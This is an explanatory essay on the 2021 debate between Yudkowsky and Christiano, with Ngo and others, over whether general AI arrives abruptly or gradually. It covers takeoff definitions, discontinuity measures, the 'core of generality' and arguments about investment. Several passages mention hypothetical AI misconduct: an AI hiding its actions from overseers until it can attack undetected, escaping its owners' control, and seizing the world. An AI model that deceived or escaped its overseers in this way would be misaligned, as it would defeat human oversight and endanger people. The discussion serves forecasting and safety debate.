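# The 2021 MIRI–Christiano Debate: Does General Intelligence Arrive Suddenly or by Degrees?

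## Who was arguing, and what was the disagreement?

The 2021 MIRI–Christiano debate was a series of online conversations about how artificial intelligence (AI) would progress from the limited systems of that year to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change, with little warning from weaker systems transforming the economy first. Paul Christiano expected AI to become more useful and more general year by year, so that the world would already look very strange shortly before AGI arrived.

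The disagreement matters in practice largely because the two sides expect different amounts of warning, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in a review of the debate, Alexander (2022), *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If Christiano is right, researchers will be able to test systems slightly below human level, and governments will see what is coming while they can still act. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers must finish the work of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) before a generally intelligent system exists, without any trial and error on the system itself.

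### The people and the conversations

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and had been writing about self-improving machines since well before current machine learning methods took over the field. By the autumn of 2021, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him and he had no promising ideas for changing it, according to MIRI's index to the conversations. Christiano came from the other main tradition in alignment research, which works on the systems companies are training. He was one of OpenAI's top alignment researchers and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to an index of people in Alexander's blog.

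The takeoff debate grew out of a discussion in early September between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, about the difficulty of alignment. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". On the afternoon of 14 September, Yudkowsky began commenting on the essay section by section. Christiano joined that night and argued with him directly.

Others joined over the following weeks. Ajeya Cotra had devised the "biological anchors" method, which forecasts AGI by comparing the computation used in AI with that used in biology. Carl Shulman had written guest posts for an earlier round of the dispute in 2008. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger were Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, and Rohin Shah was an alignment researcher from outside it. MIRI dates the most relevant conversations as follows.

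| Dates in 2021 | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 and 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Difficulty of alignment; how AI gains capability |
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Forecasting styles, computing power against new designs, concrete predictions |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; economic effects |
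| 23 September – 2 October | Open to all | Technology forecasting and gradualism |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than capability |

MIRI (2021) posted the "Takeoff Speeds" log on its blog on 22 November. Bensinger edited and posted the whole series, but he edited lightly, and MIRI describes the transcripts as deliberately raw. The speakers typed in real time, often misread each other and sometimes lost patience. Yudkowsky ended his comments on the essay by conceding that he had not written them in the calm way such arguments deserve, and Christiano at one point openly wondered whether Yudkowsky was even trying to understand him. A single line from the logs is therefore weak evidence of a considered position, much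 weaker than a claim that one of them returns to for weeks.

### From the 2008 debate to "Takeoff Speeds"

Yudkowsky had already debated a version of this question with the economist Robin Hanson. In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, they argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". MIRI later collected the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

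Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience, but a few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a few brilliant ideas in one place are not enough for a takeover.

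Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He argued that Engelbart's tools didn't change the brains of Engelbart's team, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would be improving the thing that does the improving. Their underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson trusted concepts that growth economists had tested on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky thought that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category all but assumed the conclusion, and he wanted to reason from how the machine would work. The same disagreement about method recurred almost unchanged in 2021.

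Hanson argued the other side first, and Christiano later took it up. Hanson expected the first powerful AIs to be copies of human brains run on computers. Alexander observes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which made Hanson's version look less relevant. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano (2018) restated the case for gradual change on other grounds. He argued mainly that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. He told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

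### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Christiano proposed judging its speed by world economic output alone. Takeoff is *slow* if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is *fast* if no such four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. People also call these "soft" and "hard" takeoff.

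World output now grows by roughly 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy as a whole has ever grown, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So Christiano is claiming that the world will go through a period of unprecedented growth before it reaches the stage at which forecasting breaks down. In an invented example, output starts at 100 and reaches 115, 135, 160, 200 and 400 over the next five years. Output doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff. If it instead reached 103, 106, 109, 113 and then 226, the takeoff would be fast.

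Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI has more impact sooner than the opposing view predicts. He expected AI to have already transformed much of the world by the time superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, which the opposing view denied. The word "slow" misleads almost everyone at first because it seems to mean "late".

Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He replied that the two sides do not share a fixed date for when superintelligence becomes reachable, because that date depends on one's beliefs about how intelligence grows with better designs and more computing power. In calendar time, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects *later* than he did. On the graph he thought correct, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gradually and reaches the same height some time afterwards. He seems right that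 the framing hides a disagreement about dates, but his objection does not affect the test, which depends only on the order of two doublings and not on when they happen.

Others have also criticized the vocabulary. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the term confuses how smooth takeoff is with when it happens, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses researcher Tom Davidson's later model of takeoff, Alexander compared gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

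Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano had misdescribed the fast view. In his 2018 essay, Christiano portrayed his opponents as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000%. In the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no period of 3,000% growth, until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" as an AI turned the world to its own purposes. He thought that many forces pull world output back towards its trend. Regulators delay new products, firms adopt them slowly, and even a brilliant invention adds nothing to GDP if nobody may legally use it. In his view, only an AI that could act without anyone's permission would break away from the trend.

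This makes the four-year test an awkward fit for Yudkowsky's view, since the test only works if there is still an economy to measure. But he said that if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of world output, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before that.

### Timing, capability and impact

People who argue about takeoff often conflate three questions: when AGI will arrive, whether AI systems' abilities will increase suddenly on the way there, and whether their effect on the world will.

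When AGI will arrive and how suddenly it will arrive are largely separate questions. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano believed that the world already had the essential technology in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and would scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky believed that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that it was hard to judge how far away it was. AGI could arrive suddenly in sixty years, or a gradual transition could be well under way in ten. The two questions are still partly connected. When Yudkowsky asked whether it would matter if the upheaval came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that such an early date would violate important assumptions behind his forecast. He assumed an industry that had already invested enormous sums in AI, and such an industry takes time to build.

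Capability and impact diverge more easily, since either can jump without the other. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour, when the best earlier method took a day, would be a large jump in capability. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would change very little, because design was no longer the main obstacle to getting vaccines to people. Conversely, a steady rise in ability can have a sudden impact when it crosses an important threshold. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky added a darker example, in which an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing holds back because it might get caught, but one that can hide everything attacks.

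Christiano's own test can register a fast takeoff even when progress is continuous. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the worry that AI progress may hardly show up in GDP until very late, and a reply to it gives a simple model in which human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output, which adds to it, triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output is 1/81 and the total is about 1.01, so the total just misses doubling over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would be enough to make it double.

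If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, with everything else unchanged, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only 1/8 (the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25). Total output grows by only about 12.5% over the four years before that. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the curve has no break.

So the test can go against Christiano because AI capability jumped, because it grew smoothly but very fast, or because regulators kept useful systems off the market until it was too late to matter. Only a jump would support Yudkowsky's deeper claim that a compact core of general intelligence exists and that researchers could discover it suddenly.

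### How large is a jump?

People usually measure jumps in AI capability in years of earlier progress. This unit comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the likely course of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance well above the trend projected from past results. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain. For example, machine chess ratings show a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

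Suppose the best translation program gains 2 points a year on some test and has just reached 66. Next year a new program scores 88. At the old rate, reaching that score would have taken eleven years, so it came ten years early, which is a discontinuity of about ten years. If programs had been gaining 10 points a year, the same jump would have come only about a year early. The unit therefore measures how early a result comes relative to the trend, so a field that is already moving very fast can change the world without a large discontinuity. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the choice of scale and on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts admits is a matter of judgment.

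In a later survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts researchers examined 38 trends from 21 case studies in the history of technology and found that 20 of the trends contained at least one jump of ten or more years' progress. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Because they had picked cases that looked discontinuous, 20 in 38 is not the rate for technology in general. They thought such jumps were generally rare and knew of no argument that convinced them AGI would be an exception, though they called the question open.

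The measure does not cover the first appearance of something new. When the first scooter of a new model leaves the factory, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress in a single step. AI Impacts set these cases aside as common and uninteresting, because an important new ability would nearly always also show up on some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Several of Yudkowsky's favourite examples have this form. He held that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer, and that the early nuclear piles gave almost no net power before one of them went critical. The Flyer is a leap from zero in the number of powered flights, but that does not settle whether it also broke a trend in moving people or goods.

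## What did Yudkowsky mean by a core of general intelligence?

Yudkowsky never defined the core of generality, his name for a compact kind of cognition that works far outside the tasks that produced it. He mostly described what it had done for humans. In his logged discussion with Christiano, he called it "a core of overlapping somethingness" that evolution trained on chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that later proved able to build spaceships.

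One of his examples was the first nuclear plant. Building it took physics, chemistry, metallurgy and an understanding of heat, most of which early humans had never needed. No animal was under pressure to evolve separate talents for all these subjects, though in principle one could have. Brains selected for making handaxes and water-pouches, and for competing with other humans, turned out to be enough. People also needed inventions such as writing and science, but these required no new brain, so they arrived almost instantly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky concluded that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once". He inferred from the short evolutionary path between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans that a small change of design could be enough to find one.

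Yudkowsky expected the core to be compact because he thought simple patterns generalize most widely. In a conversation with Ngo earlier that day, he explained why human goal-seeking still works in a world so unlike the one it evolved in: "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." Multiplication is a rough analogy. A pupil who learns the procedure has less to remember than one who memorizes ten thousand products, and she can also multiply numbers she has never seen. The core would be something like that procedure, but for thinking in general.

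### Deep and shallow cognition

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their conversations on 5 September by discussing deep and shallow ways of solving problems. Yudkowsky's examples of shallowness, GPT-3 and MuZero, were among the most impressive systems of the time. GPT-3 could continue almost any kind of text. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had taught itself Go, chess and dozens of video games without anyone giving it the rules. Yudkowsky said that both had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". Each did better than a chimpanzee across a wide range of tasks, yet he thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as one.

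He attributed this to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors on examples. Gradient descent stores simple patterns much faster than evolution writes genes, and it can run on many processors at once, so a network can learn from more data than any animal encounters. In any area with a massive dataset, enough overlapping patterns add up to "a weird pseudo-intelligence". Yudkowsky thought such systems did not yet generalize much outside those areas.

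Yudkowsky therefore treated breadth and depth as separate quantities. On 4 October, he and Ngo compared GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 had more breadth, since it had absorbed the vocabulary of economics and most such people have not. But he thought that, with enough pay and training, the person could learn to write better nonsense about economics than GPT-3 did. He also thought many such people could learn to multiply six-digit numbers and would easily beat GPT-3 at that task.

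Depth also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, was thinking more deeply than Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, though less deeply than some people had expected Go to require. People are bad at guessing which tasks need depth. Driving looked well suited to machine learning, but shallow techniques failed on the last 0.1% of road conditions.

This creates a problem for the concept, which Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. When a machine unexpectedly succeeds at a task, either machines have become more capable than expected or the task needed less depth than it seemed to. He took GPT-3 as some evidence of both. But nobody could measure depth independently of what systems could do, so the second explanation is always available to someone who believes in the core.

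Ngo asked which cognitive steps would be deep. Yudkowsky's examples were throwing away the generalizations behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. A deep thinker would also have to do this in unfamiliar areas, where simulating a billion training examples would be impractical.

Yudkowsky kept the rest of the list to himself. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky had no compelling account of what separates human from chimpanzee thinking. Yudkowsky replied that the world would not benefit if he won the argument by correctly listing what GPT-like systems lacked. He worried that a correct list would help people build AGI. That may be a good reason for silence, but it meant Ngo had to judge the theory without seeing its most important part.

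### Three descriptions of the decisive system

On 14 September, Christiano tried to understand why Yudkowsky thought that someone could come out of nowhere with a model that ended the world, but didn't predict that anyone would come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money. Yudkowsky agreed that regulation and general sluggishness were part of the reason. He added that the "World-ender", as he called it, would be the first thing that scaled with compute, "and/or" the first that "ate the real core of generality", and/or the first to pass a neutron multiplication factor of 1. Christiano said that he didn't believe any of these accounts, called them "bonkers" and offered to bet against them.

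Yudkowsky did not explain how the three descriptions fit together. One is about how a system's ability responds to more hardware, another is about what kind of thinking the system does, and the third is about whether its improvements to AI cause enough further improvements to keep the process going, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

"Scaled with compute" is the hardest phrase to take literally. GPT-3 already improved with size, and Christiano had pointed out that evening that Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, belonged to a family of models that got better continuously as they grew. If any improvement with size counted, the first thing to scale had already arrived without ending the world, so Yudkowsky must have meant a design whose *deep* ability grows with hardware. In one of his sketches, somebody assembles the necessary parts of a mind and then makes it a hundred times larger by using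 a hundred times as many chips.

He did not think GPT-3 was that design. In October he granted that its success was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and had more or less predicted it. But it did not convince him that researchers could reach human-level intelligence just by extending the same architecture from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 300 trillion.

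Humans show that the core can exist without scaling of this kind. They are Yudkowsky's only clear example of the core, but as he told Ngo, "human brains don't scale and mesh", so nobody can make a physicist's brain a hundred times larger. GPT-3, if he was right about it, gained from more hardware but had no core.

An AI can also have the core without a high multiplication factor. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had always regarded self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was already capable, not as the way it would reach human-level generality. A machine could therefore be as general as a person and still be too slow or too expensive for its work on AI to sustain itself. Self-improvement could also come before the core. In another of his sketches, a system that is only shallowly general helps to rebuild itself, its makers give it ten times the computing power, and the result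 builds "something deeply general instead of shallowly general". In the sketch with the hundredfold brain, the core comes first, then the extra hardware, then self-improvement.

Yudkowsky did not intend either sketch as a forecast. He complained that people treated each concrete example as if his whole worldview depended on it, and he asked those who summarized him to write that he had "sketched a hypothetical", not that he had a main scenario. The request is fair, but it leaves readers with three hypotheses and no statement of which ones he would give up if the others failed.

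### In what sense the core comes late

Yudkowsky gave no date for the core's arrival. Commenting on Ngo's written case, he agreed that at the current rate of progress there were "years, plural" left, but added that people tend to say this right up until the big thing happens. He also didn't think the core required a very sophisticated machine. Christiano's essay had argued that designers would aim for generality early, so the first general systems would be weaker in other respects than the first humans. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true" and expected AGI long before anyone was trying to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee brain.

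The core counts as late only relative to AI's economic impact. For output to double over four years before anything drastic happens, AI researchers must find a technology general enough to transform the economy, then fail to find the core while that technology spreads. Yudkowsky regarded this as an extra assumption that Christiano had presented as the default. Yudkowsky himself claimed less than people often think. He said that his view allows, but does not require, the decisive prototype to arrive without a predecessor that had 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars. He thought it more likely that there would be no such predecessor, especially if AGI came soon.

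He also gave a reason why the earlier systems would earn comparatively little. Ngo had argued that we should generally expect few sharp thresholds in AI's impact, because people will do whatever the machines can't. Yudkowsky accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion. He argued that making something wholly new usually takes many different abilities at once, so a system that is better than people at only one of them will produce "marginally new things". Companies will add that one ability to businesses that remain mostly human, take the profit and stop there.

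Yudkowsky's view left room for a lot of progress in AI before AGI. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years and there was still no AGI. "Mildly but not too surprising", Yudkowsky replied, since people could do a lot with gradient descent wherever they had huge datasets or a program could practise against itself. His examples were self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He did not rule out even economic growth of 10% a year, although he said that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

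Yudkowsky told Ngo during the MIRI conversations that no single principle prevented AI from "hanging around" for about five years at a level where it raised GDP dramatically and the world did not end. But for that to happen, he said, several smaller things would each have to go differently from what he expected.

Reaching the core might not produce a visible jump on a graph either. Christiano asked whether the curves relating a model's error to its size would look distinctive when a system reached the core. Yudkowsky asked whether those curves had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano thought they had not, or not by much. Yudkowsky said it would not badly contradict his view if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks, but generalized to some less popular tasks where it improved much faster with scale. So a smooth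 benchmark curve is weak evidence against the core unless the benchmark includes problems that require deep thinking.

### Ngo's objections

Ngo doubted that the central concepts were precise enough to predict anything. He concentrated on "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for searching through possible courses of events and picking those that score well against some goal. Yudkowsky thought any system powerful enough to save the world would have to work this way. In his summary of the argument in *3rd discussion*, Ngo compared the idea with Yudkowsky's older claims about self-improving AI. He thought both relied on one very powerful abstraction without allowing for how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He believed this had led Yudkowsky to predict a dramatic jump from a little consequentialism or self-improvement to a lot, with hardly any time in between for people to learn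 and prepare.

Yudkowsky accepted that he had gone wrong in the debate with Hanson, but he disagreed about how. In his view, progress had come from "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips), which had produced powerful systems without self-improvement. His claims about self-improvement might still be true of self-improving machines. He compared himself to a founder who worries about serving a million users, but whose company fails because he can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The failure doesn't refute the founder's theory of serving a million users, because he never had that many.

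Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. He answered that anyone who uses such a theory to make a forecast is also assuming that nothing else will happen first. Once that assumption is included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that one should learn to state such assumptions out loud. He agreed that another surprising revolution might come before AGI, but thought it unreasonable to count on one that would bring a particular benefit.

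The forecast that general intelligence will arrive abruptly depends on its core coming before any other route to great impact. In the one earlier case they could check, another route had come first.

Ngo also asked for evidence that the theory had predicted something. He asked whether Yudkowsky had said, between 2008 and 2015, which capabilities would arrive before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind", Yudkowsky replied, adding that his model gave him no reason to expect that he could make such predictions. After the series ended, Ngo wrote in MIRI's closing discussion thread that he did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions too implausible, but didn't think they were compelling enough to support as much as Yudkowsky wanted them to.

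"Deep generality" drew a similar complaint. Nate Soares, who was moderating, thought that one of the main open questions was whether it was a good concept at all. Ngo proposed a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. To memorize more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he deserved less credit for how well his view fit them. Yudkowsky replied that one could believe all this and still doubt that GPT-like designs would keep getting deeper until they matched people. Earlier designs had struggled with patterns that transformers could learn, and transformers might have the same trouble further along the spectrum.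 The disagreement is therefore narrower than the words "deep" and "shallow" suggest, since it is about whether the existing designs would stop getting deeper before they reached human depth.

Ngo's most concrete challenge was about science. AI had already beaten people at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft with systems that were useless for almost everything else, and he expected the same to happen in theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research. On 4 October he turned this into an argument about a "village idiot", or a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. If humans have the core, this person has it too. Narrow AI will presumably become better at research than this person before AGI arrives. It would then be a strange coincidence if narrow AI stopped improving in the small gap between this person and Einstein, since their brains work in nearly the same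 way.

Yudkowsky rejected the middle step. He suspected that gradient descent without much general intelligence would stop improving somewhere below the level of the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. He conceded that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

They then tried to design a test but could not agree on one. Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month and quizzing them against GPT-3 on inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and then write their own. He also denied that the result would be much evidence about scientific ability. If a later GPT could hold its own against a professor of economics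 by repeating points it had read, that would not make it able to invent anything. He thought published papers wouldn't settle the matter either, since journals had already accepted computer-generated nonsense. Some of these replies are reasonable on their own, but together they ruled out most of the tests anyone could have run in 2021.

Yudkowsky and Ngo's discussion went better once they considered a specific invention, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Yudkowsky argued that it would need new abstract concepts, much as engineers needed a mathematical understanding of heat to get steam engines working. He said AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had neither the concepts nor any way to invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, and it made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp discontinuity. It also made him expect AGI later,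 with more time to do interesting things with narrow systems first.

Yudkowsky made some concessions as well. He could not absolutely rule out a machine that did good science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though it would surprise him. He was more open to advances in mathematics. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachines that proteins could build.

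### What each reading would forbid

According to each of the three descriptions, the first system with a particular property will be decisive. People could refute any of them in advance by observing a system that had the relevant property for years without being decisive.

If the property is deep ability that grows with computing power, Yudkowsky's claim rules out a long series of larger and larger models that get steadily better at unfamiliar problems while companies sell each one. A series that only became broader would not contradict it. If the property is a multiplication factor above 1, general AI can exist for years as long as people still drive its improvement. But once AI's own improvements become self-sustaining, the world cannot carry on for years much as before.

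Yudkowsky's idea of a core rules out a lasting halfway stage in which machines reason about new subjects perhaps half as well as people do and earn large sums by it. It also rules out doing deep work by shallow methods. Yudkowsky named examples of such work in advance, including designing nanomachines, which makes it harder to dismiss a later success by calling the task shallow. The least impressive feat he was willing to rule out before the end of the world was copying a strawberry, cell by cell, to put two identical strawberries on a plate.

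## Why did Christiano expect generality to grow by degrees?

Christiano expected companies to want general AI, and to pay for weak and expensive versions of it long before anyone could build a strong one. His 2018 essay and his remarks in the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano together make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one.
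2. Developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness will rise fairly steadily, even though features that nobody is trying to improve may change abruptly.
3. If generality makes AI much more useful, developers will buy it as early as they can, and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it.
4. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will have invested so much in it that few large, easy improvements remain.
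5. Whatever a decisive system does, an earlier system will therefore have done nearly as well.

On 14 September Christiano argued that if the final system could go from modest to overwhelming power in a day, then some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached overwhelming power first.

### Nearly the same technology, much less effect

Yudkowsky disputed what Christiano inferred from the claim that something slightly worse usually comes first, but not the claim itself. He argued that a system can contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind its successor without having 95% of its ability, and that even 95% of the ability may not produce 10% of the effect. He complained that Christiano repeatedly encouraged readers of the essay to assume otherwise, and said he had trouble thinking of one clear case where that assumption held.

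Yudkowsky argued that successful inventions and companies don't always follow slightly worse versions. No earlier company, he argued, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. Nor had anyone published all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and launched a currency a year earlier that handled 10% as many transactions. He added that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slower versions of the Flyer.

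The business examples show that a near-copy of a winner can be worth almost nothing, but not that the winner had a sudden effect on the world. Bitcoin started in 2009 and took about twelve years to be worth a trillion dollars in total, and Amazon spent years as a bookshop. Yudkowsky partly granted this, saying that if one looks at whole industries rather than single companies, an industry does sometimes make money on the way to its greatest achievement.

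Christiano said he had no strong view about systems "containing 90% of the technology". His claim was about what earlier systems could do, so the Amazon example doesn't count against it. But the claim then needs more support. If "slightly worse" means "slightly worse technology", the first premise is nearly a truism and the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means "slightly less effect", the conclusion follows easily, but the premise is no longer obvious and depends on the claims about usefulness and investment.

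Christiano thought a given kind of model improves fairly smoothly with each doubling of its size or each year of research. If somebody builds the first version when it is still nearly useless, people watch it improve, but if nobody builds one until it would already be enormously valuable, the world sees a sudden jump. He thought developers nearly always build the first version too early for such a jump. For example, he guessed that Codex would quickly reach some revenue below $10 million a year, which would then double every year.

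The essay also argued from investors' motives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could presumably have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits for those six months. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if there are no thresholds in the technology, in what a mind can do with it, or in the world that mind acts on. The argument also assumes that the owners can control the weaker system well enough to profit from it. In his view, an AI strong enough to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already be strong enough to escape.

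### Buying generality early

Christiano thought designers could make an AI "universal", able to learn anything given time, before they fixed its other weaknesses. If universality is valuable, they will accept a system that runs less quickly or cheaply to get it sooner, so the first universal systems will be poor ones. He thought people misjudge general AI because they picture today's systems as handicapped humans. On that picture, the handicap shrinks each year, and when it reaches zero the AI becomes universal and a sudden takeoff begins.

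The exception would be a "secret sauce", Christiano's name for an ingredient without which no amount of money or time produces generality. He doubted that AI had one, because such ingredients seemed uncommon in the history of technology and past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. When he asked his opponents for their best examples, Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and attention to stability, transformers for predicting text and, above all, human intelligence. Yudkowsky added a subtler candidate, the ability to combine many known pieces into a complicated system, which he thought only DeepMind had.

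Christiano also claimed in the essay that researchers could already build universal AIs if they tried. Given enough time, such systems would learn on their own and reach arbitrarily high ability. He thought nobody had built them because they would be extremely slow and universality did not yet help performance much.

Suppose, for example, that a crude universal system needs 1,000 days for a job that a specialized program does in one, and that research halves the system's time every year. The universal system catches up after about ten years. Two years before that, it is still four times slower, but some companies already use it for jobs that no specialized program can do. The system is general from the start, and research makes it gradually more practical to use.

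Yudkowsky said he had no idea where Christiano was going with this argument. He guessed that Christiano thought fast takeoff depended on universality being hard to reach and arriving late, so that showing it was already available would refute fast takeoff. Christiano had written that his reasons were too complicated to set out in the essay and that his case did not rest on them. His claim is therefore a striking assertion with no worked-out system behind it, and it should carry little weight.

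Yudkowsky had a better objection to the rest of this part of the argument. Even if the first general AI is weak, somebody might see an exciting result and give it 100 times more computing power, and nothing in the essay shows that it would then take five years to become dangerous. The system might also start with strengths that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic, fluent programming and access to its own code. So even if general AI first appears in a weak form, the decisive version could follow very soon after. The length of that interval depends largely on how much money developers still have in reserve when the weak version appears, which is why Christiano's argument relies so heavily on investment.

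### Crowded fields and secrets

Christiano expected improvements to come more easily in fields where people have spent little. In 2021 he estimated annual research and development spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware. By the time AI could do most of its own research, he expected spending to be more like trillions. He said that a single project can still go from failing to working when somebody tells its programmers about a better training method, but that the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

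Christiano used the same reasoning to explain past jumps in performance. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered the field. Spending per project rose suddenly, so performance did too, though he estimated the jump at only a few years' worth of progress. He acknowledged that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all its history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

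When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the point a few days later, Christiano proposed as a general rule that a group can make giant improvements if it is large compared with all earlier efforts in its area. A small group, he argued, has to be lucky or much smarter than everyone else to do the same, and its chances shrink as the field grows. He accepted that small groups had produced AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition, and later the transformer. But he thought the transformer was a much smaller advance than AlexNet, and he expected the next such advances to be smaller still.

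Yudkowsky thought the real world does not work this way. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on *secrets*, meaning things that people could find out but few yet know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's essay requires a world with no secrets about AGI. In that world, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key path before somebody else has spent $100 million on it, so everyone with money must already know which path it is. He said such a world would have had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 appeared, because someone would have calculated what they were worth.

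Yudkowsky also thought that a field's total spending conceals how thinly the money is spread. The Wrights' workshop spent a negligible amount compared with all spending on vehicles, as did the first nuclear pile compared with all military research. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype came from outside the most heavily funded work. He did not insist on this and could imagine AGI coming from the most crowded part of the industry, though that sounded less like the history of technology he knew.

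Christiano answered that AI is unusually hard to divide up in this way. A decisive method could stay outside mainstream work only if it helped with general problem-solving but not with the things people were already doing with machine learning. He found that unlikely, "since it's all the same stuff". The argument about investment seems to me to depend on this point. Aeroplanes and steamships had little in common, so money spent on ships did nothing to advance flight. If most AI products come from the same few methods, money spent on any of them pays for exploring the methods they share.

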